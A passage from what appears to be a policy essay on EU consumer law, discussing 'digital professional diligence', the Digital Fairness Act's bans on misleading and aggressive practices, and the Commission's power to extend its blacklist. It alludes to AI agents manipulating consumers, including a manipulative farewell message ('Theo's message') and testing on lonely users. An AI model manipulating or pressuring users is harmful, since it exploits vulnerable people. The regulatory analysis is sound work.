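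Neutral law arguably already requires prevention, because the 2005 directive holds businesses to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of them. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes updating this to "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting its advantage over consumers online. This would give courts a useful standard, but a company that wants to obey it would still need to know how many simulated goodbyes are enough, whether to include lonely users among them, and what records to keep. Detailed rules can answer those questions before anyone is harmed, though regulators will have to revise them as the technology changes.

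The law should therefore prohibit deception, threats and manipulation whoever or whatever carries them out, and add duties of testing, record-keeping and disclosure for software that creates extra risk. The Digital Fairness Act roughly follows this pattern, with general bans on misleading and aggressive practices and special rules for agents. It is less consistent about how the bans can change, because the Commission could add practices to the digital part of the blacklist by itself, but adding one to the rest would take new legislation. Sibony and colleagues want the Commission's power to cover the whole list. If call centres copied Theo's message, the Commission could ban it on screens by itself, but a ban on using it by telephone would have to wait for Parliament and the member states.
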